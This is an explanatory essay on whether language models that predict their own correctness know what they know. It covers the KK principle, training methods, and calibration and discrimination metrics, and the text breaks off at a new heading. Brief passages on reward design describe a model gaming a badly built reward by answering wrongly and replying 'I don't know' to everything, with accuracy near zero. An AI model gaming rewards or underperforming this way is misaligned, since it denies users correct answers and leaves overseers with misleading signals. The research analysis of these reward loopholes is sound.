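# Whether a language model that predicts its own correctness knows that it knows

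## What has to be judged

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing word by word, and it answers questions the same way. Researchers can also train a model to estimate, before it answers, how likely it is to answer correctly. This estimate is a self-prediction. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models at the AI company Anthropic to make self-predictions and found them accurate on quiz questions. Philosophers have long asked what it takes to know that one knows something, and accurate self-prediction raises that question for machines.

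One question in TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions common in this research, is which Lloyd Webber musical premiered in the United States on 10 December 1993. Suppose a model replies "85% likely that I can answer this" and then gives the right answer, *Sunset Boulevard*. The conclusion that the model knew the answer and knew that it knew combines three claims that need to be judged separately: that the prediction is reliable, that it rests on something an outside observer lacks, and that it is knowledge the model has about its own knowledge.

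### Three claims about one reply

Reliability is the most modest of these, and a single success is little evidence of it. A model that replied "85%" to every question would have produced the same exchange. Only a long run of predictions can be reliable or unreliable. The model should be right on about 85% of the questions to which it assigns 85% (calibration), and it should assign higher numbers to the questions it answers correctly than to those it answers wrongly (discrimination).

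The claim of privileged access is stronger. It compares the model with an outside predictor, meaning a person or another model that predicts the same answers without seeing the first model's internal states. In philosophy, having privileged access means having "some special way of grasping a fact" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to Self-Knowledge*). *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a correct self-report that lacks it. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, wakes the person and shows them the thermometer, and the person correctly reports a fever. The report is about the speaker's own body and is caused by the state of that body, but anyone in the room could have reported the fever from the same reading.

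Nothing inside a language model is private in principle, because an engineer who has the model's files can read every number it computes. Song and colleagues therefore take the amount of computation into account. On their definition, a system introspects if it gets information about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that a third party could run with equal or less computation. For self-prediction, the comparison can be simpler. Privileged access means that the model has information about its own states that a predictor working from the question and the public record lacks, even if an engineer could extract it.

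Beyond both lies the claim that the model has second-order knowledge: it knows that it knows the answer.

A model can predict its own correctness reliably without having privileged access to what it knows. A teacher can often tell which exam questions a pupil will get right without seeing the pupil's thoughts, and models seem able to do the same for each other. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, found that a model generally predicted its own correctness no better than an unrelated model did. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports a similar result for behaviour. Several models each predicted their own behaviour, and the average of the other models' self-predictions matched a given model's behaviour better than its own prediction did.

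Privileged access does not guarantee second-order knowledge either. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that every computation in a language model runs over its internal states. A model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative reads out those states, yet nobody concludes that it is introspecting. One state can vary with another without being *about* it. For example, a frightened person's racing pulse carries information that a bystander may lack, but it is not the person's knowledge of being afraid.

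Second-order knowledge may not need privileged access. Someone who has forgotten how well they did in chemistry can look up their old marks. According to one family of theories, which Singh and colleagues trace to the philosopher Peter Carruthers, people learn about their own minds through the same kind of inference they apply to other people. Whether inference from one's own cues can count as knowing that one knows is a philosophical question that experiments on reliability or access cannot answer alone.

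### Knowing, and knowing that one knows

First-order knowledge is knowledge about the world, such as knowing that *Sunset Boulevard* premiered in the United States on 10 December 1993. Second-order knowledge is knowing that one has such knowledge. Logicians write K for "one knows that" and p for any proposition, so Kp is the first-order state and KKp is the second-order one.

The best-known thesis about the relation between them is the KK principle:

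Kp → KKp

In words, the principle is that anyone who knows that p also knows that they know it. A weaker version requires only that they be *in a position* to know that they know it. The principle's modern source is the logician Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* treats as the foundational text of its field.

Hintikka had a demanding concept of knowledge in mind. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* reconstructs his argument, one knows p only if one's evidence is so strong that no further inquiry could give one a reason to stop believing p. If the evidence left open the possibility that one does not know p, further inquiry might reveal that one does not know it, and that would be a reason to stop believing it. Evidence strong enough for knowledge must therefore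 rule out that possibility, so anyone who knows p can know that they know it.

On less demanding concepts of knowledge, the principle looks doubtful. Reliabilists hold, roughly, that knowledge is true belief that comes from a reliable process. On this view, a person who forms a true belief in this way knows it even if they know nothing about the process, and they may have no way of finding out that they know it.

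The KK principle concerns every case of knowledge, whereas the question about language models is whether a model knows that it knows in a given case, such as when one replied "85%" to the Lloyd Webber question. Establishing whether the principle is true would not answer that question. If the principle is false, some knowers can still know that they know. If it is true of Hintikka's demanding concept of knowledge, one would first have to show that a model knows the date of a premiere in that sense, which seems unlikely for a fact it recalls correctly in seventeen attempts out of twenty.

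All this presupposes that a model has first-order knowledge. One can grant this for the sake of argument, perhaps in the modest sense of tacit knowledge that Budding (2025) defends in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*. In this sense, a model knows a fact if it contains a structure that represents the fact and causally guides its output. Whether language models know anything is disputed, as Budding acknowledges, and Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) surveyed 100 professional philosophers and computer scientists on the question.

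### How a model arrives at an answer

The experiments on self-prediction intervene at particular points in a model's working, so a rough picture of that working is needed.

A model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes how each layer takes the current vectors, computes something from them and adds the result to them, so that information accumulates. The vectors at each layer are the model's hidden states. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token that could come next, and the scores into probabilities.

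After the model processes the last token of the question about Lloyd Webber, its hidden states at that token can carry information about the whole question, but it has not yet produced any of the answer. A self-prediction made at this point has to draw on those states. It may reflect the question's wording, or something the model learned in training that the wording has called up.

To produce text, the program draws a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the input and repeats the process. This is sampling. A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. If z_i is the score of token i and T the temperature, the token's probability is

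p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

At a temperature of 1, the program samples from the model's probabilities unchanged, and as the temperature approaches zero, it nearly always picks the most likely token. Because of sampling, the same model can answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next. A prediction of 85% therefore has a meaning even for a single question, and it is exactly right if seventeen of twenty sampled answers are correct. Kadavath and colleagues sampled thirty answers to each question at temperature 1 and used the share of correct ones as the target for the prediction.

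The model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning is a further, usually much shorter, round of training on chosen examples to adapt the weights to a particular task. Training a model to predict whether it will answer correctly is fine-tuning in which the examples are the model's own past successes and failures.

A probe, by contrast, leaves the model unchanged. Researchers record the model's hidden states for many questions, note which questions it then answers correctly, and train a small separate classifier to tell the two groups apart. The simplest classifier multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability. In *Masked by Consensus*, for example, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) read the hidden states at the final token of the question, in every fifth layer.

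*What do your logits know?* (2026) explains the usual reasoning that the better the classifier does, the more accessible the information must be in the hidden states. But the evidence is correlational, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* cautions. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain a sign that the answer will be correct, but not that the model uses that sign when it replies "85%".

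### Where an accurate prediction could come from

An accurate self-prediction has at least four possible sources, and they differ in how much of them an outside predictor could use.

One cue a model could use to predict its own correctness is how hard the question is for anyone. "What is 36 plus 32?" is easy for practically every current model. "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" is obscure, and the largest model that Kadavath and colleagues trained gave itself an 18% chance of getting it right. A good quizmaster who had never heard of the model might have given about the same number, so the low figure may not reflect any knowledge the model has of itself. The researchers noted that their model could be learning "how hard is this question in general?" instead of whether it knew the answer itself.

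The model's past record on a type of question is another source of evidence. If it got 85 of its last 100 questions about musical theatre right, 85% is a sensible forecast for the next one, and making that forecast requires knowing only the question's topic. Xiao and colleagues observe that a language model, unlike a human forecaster, generally has no built-in log of its earlier results. The record can still influence its predictions through fine-tuning or through past examples placed in its input. An outsider who keeps the same record has the same evidence, so a prediction can be tailored to one model without relying on privileged access.

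A model may also predict its own correctness from how familiar the names in the question are. Andrew Lloyd Webber appears in a great deal of text, so his name may be familiar to a model whatever it has retained about him. Familiarity is a fair guide to correctness, since models tend to have learned more about people who are much written about, but it can mislead. If the question were who gave Lloyd Webber his first piano lesson, the name would be just as familiar, but the model would be far less likely to have learned the answer. Singh and colleagues cite 1997 work by the psychologist Asher Koriat on how people's apparent insight into what they have memorised can likewise stem from familiarity rather than from the memory itself. An outsider can use some of the same information, because the fame of a name is public and another model trained on similar text will find much the same names familiar.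 But a particular model's internal response to a name is not public, and it could differ from the outsider's estimate where that model's training text was unusual.

Finally, the model may try to retrieve the answer, and its prediction may depend on how strongly one answer stands out. Processing the question might favor *Sunset Boulevard* far more than any other title, or favor three musicals about equally. Ashuach and colleagues count a question's topic and the kinds of things it mentions as public, and the success of memory retrieval as private to the model. An outsider who has only the question cannot tell how well this model's retrieval went.

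An outsider who can also ask the model the same question many times gets some evidence of whether it knows the answer, because scattered answers suggest that it doesn't know the fact well. This evidence is imperfect. Kadavath and colleagues found that the spread of sampled answers helped separate known from unknown trivia, but that on programming problems their larger models often gave many different correct answers. Repeated sampling also takes more computation than a single pass over the question, so by the standard of Song and colleagues, an outsider's success with it would not rule out that the model has privileged access.

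For the Lloyd Webber question, the sources may well all support a high prediction, because the composer is famous, the model has a good record on musicals, and the title comes readily. A correct "85%" could therefore have come from any of them. Separating them requires cases where they would lead to different predictions, such as a famous name attached to a fact the model never learned, or a question that most models miss and this one gets right. Another test is to teach the model the single missing fact. If the prediction depends on retrieval, it should rise, even though the question's difficulty for other models, the model's past record on the topic and the fame of the name have not changed.

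## Training a model to predict whether it will answer correctly

A language model normally outputs a score for every possible next token, so training it to predict its own correctness requires choosing where in the model the prediction should come from. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues considered two options. The first was to ask the model "With what confidence could you answer this question?" and train it to write a percentage. They had hoped that a model trained this way would adapt to new kinds of question after seeing a few examples, but early experiments showed no major gains. They therefore chose the second option, a value head, which is a small extra output that turns the hidden state at a token into a single probability without changing the next-token scores.

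Later researchers have returned to having models state their predictions in words. In the 2026 paper *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, for example, the model fills in "Accuracy prediction: X%" for questions such as "What is 48213 * 87?", in a prompt that doesn't ask it to give the product.

### From thirty answers to one probability

To train the value head, Kadavath and colleagues first measured how often the model answered each trivia question correctly. They placed 10 other trivia questions with their answers before the question so that the model would reply in the expected short form, because a program marked the replies by comparing strings of text. The model then produced 30 answers at temperature 1. If 20 were correct and 10 were wrong, the question went into the training set 30 times, as 20 copies labeled "I know" and 10 labeled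 "I don't know".

For each copy, the value head reads the hidden state at the question's last token and gives a probability q. The training penalty, called cross-entropy loss, is −log q if the label is "I know" and −log(1 − q) if it is "I don't know". Over the thirty copies the total is

L(q) = −20 log q − 10 log(1 − q)

The total loss is smallest where 20/q = 10/(1 − q), which gives q = 2/3. With natural logarithms, the average loss per copy would be 0.84 for a prediction of 90%, against 0.64 for a prediction of two thirds. The labels contradict each other, and no single label contains a probability, but the model learns one from their proportions.

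The researchers trained the whole model along with the value head, so the hidden states could change to make the prediction easier, whereas a probe would leave them unchanged. Because the labels were so noisy, the researchers used a third of the original training's learning rate and unusually large batches of 7,680 labelled copies. The labels describe the model as it was when it gave the thirty answers, before this fine-tuning.

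The model learns to predict its rate of success, which can be high even when it lacks the relevant knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example "Name a composite integer in the range [1,100]". A composite number is a product of two smaller whole numbers, and about three quarters of the numbers up to 100 are composite. A model that picked numbers at random would have a P(IK) of about 75% without knowing what "composite" means.

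### What carried over from trivia to other tasks

On trivia questions kept out of the training set, the larger models' predictions were very well calibrated. In a harder test, Kadavath and colleagues trained on trivia alone and then asked for predictions about other tasks: arithmetic, writing Python functions, LAMBADA (supplying a missing word in a passage) and GSM8K (school math word problems). They then trained a second version on trivia and all of these tasks except GSM8K.

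The table gives their results for the largest model, with 52 billion weights. AUROC is the chance that a question the model usually gets right receives a higher prediction than one it usually gets wrong, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The Brier score is the average squared gap between prediction and outcome. Lower is better, and a constant prediction of 50% scores 0.25.

| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier, trained on trivia only | Brier, trained on four tasks |
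|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K (in neither training set) | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

After training on trivia alone, the model ranked arithmetic problems better than it ranked trivia questions, with an AUROC of 0.928. But its stated probabilities for arithmetic were still inaccurate, with a Brier score of 0.194, not far below the 0.25 it would get by always predicting 50%. A model can rank problems well without giving accurate probabilities. For example, if it gave 30% to every sum it gets right and 10% to every sum it gets wrong, its ranking would be perfect, but its squared error on each correct sum would be 0.49. When the training included arithmetic, the Brier score dropped to 0.042.

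Little transferred to LAMBADA. The trivia-trained model gave uniformly low predictions, and its Brier score of 0.431 was worse than it would have got by always predicting 50%. Training on LAMBADA itself fixed this.

GSM8K is the only task left out of both training sets, and the wider training raised the AUROC on it from 0.624 to 0.752. Kadavath and colleagues warn that the Brier scores for this task make the model's predictions look better than they are, because it gets most of the problems wrong and a low prediction is therefore usually close to the outcome. Calibration improved, but the model went from mostly underconfident to overconfident. On an unfamiliar task, such a model could give a user some help in judging which of two problems it is more likely to answer correctly, but a user who reads its "70%" as seven in ten could be badly misled.

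### Rewarding the answer and the prediction together

The 2022 procedure first collects the model's answers, then trains it to predict whether they are correct. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) train answering and prediction together. Their method is called Evolution Strategy for Metacognitive Alignment (ESMA), where metacognition means monitoring one's own thinking. The model receives each trivia question twice, in separate contexts. In one it answers the question, and in the other it replies "Yes" or "No" to the prompt "Do you know the answer to the following question?" Because the contexts are separate, the model cannot base its "Yes" on an answer it has just written.

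The two replies earn a joint reward. "Yes" earns 2 points if the answer in the other context is correct and 0 if it is wrong. "No" earns 1 point either way. If the model's chance of answering correctly is p, "Yes" earns 2p points on average, which is more than "No" earns only when p is above one half.

A simpler reward, which gives one point whenever "Yes" goes with a correct answer or "No" with a wrong one, gives the model an incentive to answer wrongly. The model can always produce a wrong answer, but it can produce a correct one only if it has learned the fact, so it can get the maximum reward by answering every question wrongly and always replying "No". Park and colleagues tried this reward on a model with 1.5 billion weights, and the model came to answer "I don't know" to every direct question, with accuracy near zero. When they slowed the training down, accuracy still fell from 43%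 to 36%. The joint reward removes the incentive because a "No" gets one point whether the answer is right or wrong, and only a correct answer with a "Yes" gets two.

To improve the reward, ESMA uses random variation and selection. Ordinary training works out how each weight should change to reduce the error in a single run of the model, but this reward depends on two separate runs. Park and colleagues instead make many copies of the model and add a different set of small random numbers, ε_i, to the weights of each copy. Each copy answers both kinds of question and receives a score F_i, standardised so that the average copy scores zero. The weights θ of the next generation are

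θ_new = θ + α · (1/N) Σ_i F_i ε_i

where N is the number of copies and α sets the size of the step. Random changes that raised the reward count positively and changes that lowered it count negatively. The cycle then repeats.

ESMA made the "Yes" and "No" replies better at separating correct from wrong answers in all five small models for which the main experiment reports results before and after training. Accuracy also rose in four of the five, in one case from 36% to 51%, so in those models the replies could match the answers better because the answers changed, the replies changed, or both. In the fifth model, which has 1.5 billion weights, accuracy fell by one percentage point while the match improved, so better answering cannot explain the improvement.

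Reinforcement learning can also optimise such a reward. The model produces outputs, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring outputs more likely. In tests by Park and colleagues, a common reinforcement learning algorithm called GRPO also improved the small models' self-predictions, but by less than ESMA and with about four times the computation. A version of the 2022 approach, which trained the smallest model on "Yes" and "No" labels taken from its own results, helped even less and reduced the model's accuracy from 43% to 39%.

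### Reinforcement learning with a calibration reward

According to *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reinforcement learning that explicitly targets confidence has become the leading approach because models without such training are poor at stating their confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) present an influential version in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, are usually trained with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This rewards a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer and penalizes a wrong guess no more than declining to answer.

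Damani and colleagues have the model write its reasoning, its answer and then a confidence q. With c equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

An answer given with 85% confidence gets a reward of 0.98 if it is correct and −0.72 if it is wrong. If an answer's true chance of being correct is p, the model maximizes its average reward by stating a confidence of p, which gives an average of p². Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

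The reward needs both parts. Without the first c, the model could get a perfect score by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, the same loophole as in the agreement-only reward. The choice of penalty in the second part also matters. Suppose the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being correct. If the logarithmic penalty from the 2022 procedure replaced the squared one, giving that answer with an honest 30% confidence would earn about −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0. Kadavath and colleagues could use the logarithmic penalty safely because their model had already given its thirty answers and could not change them to suit the prediction.

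Damani and colleagues started from a model with 7 billion weights. In one set of experiments they used HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model often lacked information it needed. Replacing the ordinary reward with the calibration reward lowered accuracy from 63.0% to 62.1% and reduced the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy from 0.37 to 0.03. On mathematics problems the gap fell from 0.26 to 0.10, again with almost no loss of accuracy. On six other collections of questions, the model trained on HotpotQA with the calibration reward had an average gap of 0.21, compared with 0.46 under the ordinary reward. This was much better, but a reader relying on its percentages would still often be misled, much as with the trivia-trained model on new tasks in 2022.

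These confidences come after the answer, so they are closer to P(True) than to P(IK). The later *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same combined reward but adds a confidence for the reasoning to the one for the answer. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that badly designed rewards reduce accuracy mainly on harder questions. One would expect this, since a model that is likely to fail anyway loses little reward by answering badly with low confidence.

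### Does training reveal a signal or teach an inference?

This training could work in two ways. The model's hidden states may already carry a signal that it will succeed, which training connects to an output. Or training may teach the model a new inference, for example that it tends to fail on questions about old television programmes. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) say in *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey of the field, that the effect of such training on metacognitive abilities remains unclear.

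Some of the signal exists before models are trained to predict their own correctness. Park and colleagues compared the probabilities that three untrained models of different sizes gave to "Yes" and "No". Here "untrained" means only that the models had no training in self-prediction. The comparison separated correct from wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.67, 0.60 and 0.68. After ESMA, all three reached about 0.75. In two of the three models, most of the final advantage over chance (0.5) was present before this training.

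Damani and colleagues found that after ordinary reinforcement learning on HotpotQA, a model's written confidence distinguished correct answers from wrong ones no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50. But the probabilities the same model gave to the words of its answer reached 0.72. A model trained with the calibration reward reached 0.69 with its written confidence, so that training may have done little more than teach the model to state what the probabilities already contained. This explanation fails on mathematics, where the answer's probabilities were almost useless, at 0.52, but the calibration-trained model's written confidence reached 0.67.

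Park and colleagues also found that applying only the largest tenth of ESMA's weight changes to the smallest model produced about three quarters of the improvement. They suggest that a specialised part of the network may be involved. This is weak evidence that the signal existed before training, because the largest tenth of the changes makes up far more than a tenth of the total change, and a small adjustment could either install a new rule or connect an existing signal.

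The training labels are one reason to think the model's prediction is a new inference. They give the model a record of past results that it otherwise lacks, and learning from them could produce accurate predictions even if its hidden states did not previously distinguish known from unknown answers. The LAMBADA results fit this account, since the AUROC rose from 0.606 to 0.853 once the training set included labels from several tasks, including LAMBADA. Kadavath and colleagues also report a result that fits it. One of their models learned to predict a second model's successes about as well as the second model could, although the second model was worse than the first at predicting the first model's successes.

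Damani and colleagues also compared two ways of predicting whether the ordinarily trained model's answers were correct. A probe on its final layer reached an AUROC of only 0.55 on HotpotQA and 0.65 on mathematics. A separate model, trained to read the question and the written solution, reached 0.66 and 0.78. A system without access to the first model's hidden states can evidently learn much of what it needs for these predictions from the text. The hidden states may still contain the information, because a simple probe of one layer can miss what is stored elsewhere or in a more complicated form.

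Each account can be right about a different part of the prediction. The model seems to learn the numerical scale largely from the training. When Park and colleagues applied an existing calibration method to a model with 3 billion weights, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 73 percentage points to 2, while the AUROC, which measures the ranking, rose only from 0.60 to 0.64. The ranking seems to depend more on what the model had already learned before this training. For example, training on trivia alone produced a good ranking of arithmetic problems.

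Even a signal that existed before the training may only track how hard a problem is for anyone. Kadavath and colleagues' arithmetic set ranged from "What is 4 plus 9?" to problems such as 622 × 363 − 596, and a person could rank many of them in much the same order by counting digits.

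## Measuring the prediction: calibration and discrimination

The trivia-trained model of 2022 ranked arithmetic problems well, but its stated probabilities for them were far off. No single number shows both facts, so researchers report several. The choice of score matters because a predictor that cannot tell questions apart can still get a perfect result on one of the most common scores.

### Three predictors and 100 questions

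Suppose a model answers 100 quiz questions and gets 70 right. Three predictors estimate the probability that it gets each question right. Predictor A gives every question the same probability. Predictors B and C sort the questions into the same two groups, but B gives the groups different probabilities than C does.

| Predictor | Prediction | Number of questions | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
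| A | 0.70 | 100 | 70 |
| B | 0.95 | 60 | 57 |
| B | 0.325 | 40 | 13 |
| C | 0.60 | 60 | 57 |
| C | 0.10 | 40 | 13 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far the stated probabilities lie from the actual success rates. It collects similar predictions into bins, takes the gap between average prediction and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |acc_b − conf_b|

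Here n_b is the number of questions in bin b, N is the total number of questions, acc_b is the share answered correctly and conf_b is the average prediction. Predictor A has a single bin, where it predicts 0.70 and 70% of the answers are correct, so its error is 0. Predictor B's error is also 0, because its average predictions in its two bins, 0.95 and 0.325, match the shares answered correctly, 57 of 60 and 13 of 40. Predictor C's predictions are too low by 0.35 on 60 questions and by 0.225 on the other 40, so its error is 0.6 × 0.35 + 0.4 × 0.225 = 0.30.

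AUROC comes from counting pairs of one correctly and one wrongly answered question:

AUROC = (pairs in which the correct one has the higher prediction + ½ · tied pairs) / all pairs

With 70 correct and 30 wrong answers there are 2,100 pairs. Predictor B puts 1,539 of them in the right order (57 × 27) and 39 in the wrong order (13 × 3). The other 522 are ties, because both questions are in the same group. Each tie counts as half, so B's AUROC is (1,539 + 261) / 2,100 = 0.857. Predictor C has the same AUROC because it sorts the questions the same way. For A every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5.

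With q_i for the prediction and c_i for the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong), the Brier score is

Brier = (1/N) Σ_i (q_i − c_i)²

| Predictor | ECE (0 is best) | AUROC (1 is best) | Brier score (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| B | 0 | 0.857 | 0.116 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.857 | 0.21 |

Predictor A is perfectly calibrated, but it uses only the model's overall accuracy of 70% and no information about individual questions. It still gets the same Brier score as C, which identifies 60 questions that the model almost always answers correctly.

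The tie arises because the Brier score adds up two different things. If p is the overall success rate and all predictions within a bin are equal, then

Brier = p(1 − p) − Σ_b (n_b / N)(acc_b − p)² + Σ_b (n_b / N)(acc_b − conf_b)²

The first term, 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, is the score for always predicting the overall rate, as A does. The second is how much a predictor improves on that score by separating easy questions from hard ones, which is 0.094 for both B and C. The third is the penalty for predicting probabilities that don't match how often the answers are correct. It is zero for B and 0.094 for C, which cancels C's improvement.

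C's fault is much easier to repair than A's. Someone with a set of marked questions can find out that C's "0.60" means 95% and its "0.10" means 32.5%, and then read C as if it were B. This doesn't work for A, because A gives every question the same number. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) accordingly treats the raw P(IK) of language models as a signal that must be recalibrated on marked questions before it can be read as a probability of being correct.

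### Low calibration error in practice

Predictors much like A appear in real evaluations. In *TCSAlgBench* (2026), models wrote proofs in theoretical computer science and stated their confidence in each one. An external verifier accepted only 2.3% of the proofs by Claude Opus 4.8 at one of its settings, and the model's calibration error, measured as the root mean square of the gaps, was 2.0%. A model that gave every proof a confidence of zero would have had an error of 2.3%. The paper warns that the low error does not show that the model could identify its few accepted proofs. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) notes that some calibration methods reach almost zero ECE by flattening their scores.

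Binning can hide calibration errors. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.90 to being correct on questions it always gets right, and 1.00 on an equal number of questions of which it gets 90% right. If both sets of predictions fall into one bin, the average prediction and the accuracy are both 0.95, so the measured error for that bin is zero. The choice of bins also varies between studies. Kadavath and colleagues put the same number of predictions into each of ten bins, whereas *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses ten bins of equal width.

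Language models also tend to state only a few round numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a confidence from 0 to 100 and found that each model's three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of the questions, but only 79% of those answers were correct. When predictions are this concentrated, most bins are sparse or empty, and the ECE depends heavily on the model's accuracy at two or three values.

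### "Do you know the answer?"

When a model replies "Yes" or "No", as in the ESMA experiments, the obvious score, the share of replies that match whether its answer was correct, can be misleading, as Park and colleagues show. On trivia questions, Gemini 3 Flash's replies matched its correctness 90.71% of the time. But the model answered 92.68% of the questions correctly, so it would have scored higher by always saying "Yes".

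Park and colleagues therefore use a measure from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how well people tell a signal from noise. It needs two rates. The hit rate H is the share of correctly answered questions to which the model said "Yes", and the false-alarm rate F is the share of wrongly answered questions to which it said "Yes". The measure is

d′(type 2) = z(H) − z(F)

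The function z converts a proportion to a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. "Type 2" means the judgment is about the model's own answer, not the world. A d′ of 0 means the model answers "Yes" equally often whether it is right or wrong. Park and colleagues describe a d′ of 0.5 as low, 1.0 as moderate and 2.5 or more as close to perfect. If predictor B answered "Yes" to its 60 high-rated questions and "No" to the rest, its hit rate would be 57/70, its false-alarm rate 3/30 and its d′ about 2.2.

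d′ uses z, instead of subtracting one rate from the other, to separate discrimination from a general readiness to say "Yes". Suppose each question produces an internal signal that is stronger on average for questions the model gets right, and the model says "Yes" whenever the signal passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. If the signals for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, d′ is the distance between the curves, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

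Park and colleagues report the accuracy, the share of "Yes" replies, and the share of those replies that went with wrong answers. The hit and false-alarm rates below are calculated from these three figures.

| Model | Answers correct | Replies matching correctness | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7% | 90.7% | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| GPT 5.2 | 85.2% | 84.7% | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
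| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.2% | 81.9% | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35.7% | 62.7% | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 3B after ESMA | 51.2% | 69.6% | 0.71 | 0.31 | 1.02 |

Gemini 3 Flash replied "Yes" to 88% of the questions it later got wrong. With the same d′ of 0.68 and a threshold halfway between the two curves, it would have replied "Yes" to about 63% of the questions it got right and 37% of those it got wrong, which is far from reliable self-knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the lowest match of the three commercial models and the highest d′. It replied "No" far more often, and 82% of those replies were for questions it got right, which greatly lowered its match. But it still replied "Yes" much more often when it was right than when it was wrong.

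ESMA raised d′ in the five small models from 0.04–0.64 to 0.89–1.02. Qwen2.5 3B, which has 3 billion weights, reached the highest value, 1.02, and exceeded all three commercial models. But it had trained on the same kind of trivia as the test, and the commercial models had no ESMA training, so the comparison shows what the training can do, not which model is better at judging itself in general.

### Scores for newer models

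Most studies of later models measure confidence stated with or after the answer, so their results are not directly comparable with the figures above. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) is an exception. It asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their chance of success before they answered. Averaged over the two models, the AUROC was 0.61 on factual questions and 0.73 on logical ones. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, 2025) also had models predict their success on tasks. All were overconfident. Most discriminated better than chance, but newer and larger models generally did no better than others, though Claude models did improve.

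Confidence given together with the answer can do better. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, put 1,500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional subjects, to 33 models. The AUROC ranged from 0.498 for the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 0.792 and GPT-5.4 only 0.649. High accuracy makes these figures less certain because it leaves few errors to compare with the correct answers. When Cacioli divided the questions into six subject groups of up to 250, a model typically made about 20 errors per group, and in some cases only two.

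In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 private four-option questions. Some needed calculation or spatial reasoning, some asked for a particular word in a well-known book, and some were practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score among the models, at 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

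The similar scores may not mean that the human and the models are equally good at predicting their own correctness, as predictor A shows. Gemini answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so assigning 0.827 to every answer would already have scored about 0.143. The volunteer answered 70.5% correctly, and the same strategy would have scored about 0.208. The volunteer's confidence ratings roughly halved this constant-prediction score, while Gemini's cut its own by a little over a quarter, so much of Gemini's good Brier score comes from its higher accuracy.

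Calibration remains a problem for later models. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was the best calibrated of eight models on MMMU-Pro, a demanding test with images, but its average confidence still exceeded its accuracy by 10 percentage points. The direction of the error can differ between models. In *AgentTime* (2026), models estimated their own scores after long programming tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol consistently overestimated, in several cases giving itself a score in the mid-90s for work that earned less than 50%. Claude Opus 5 underestimated most of the time, typically by more than 10 points. A steady underestimate, like predictor C's, may hide good discrimination.

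### Correcting for ability at the task

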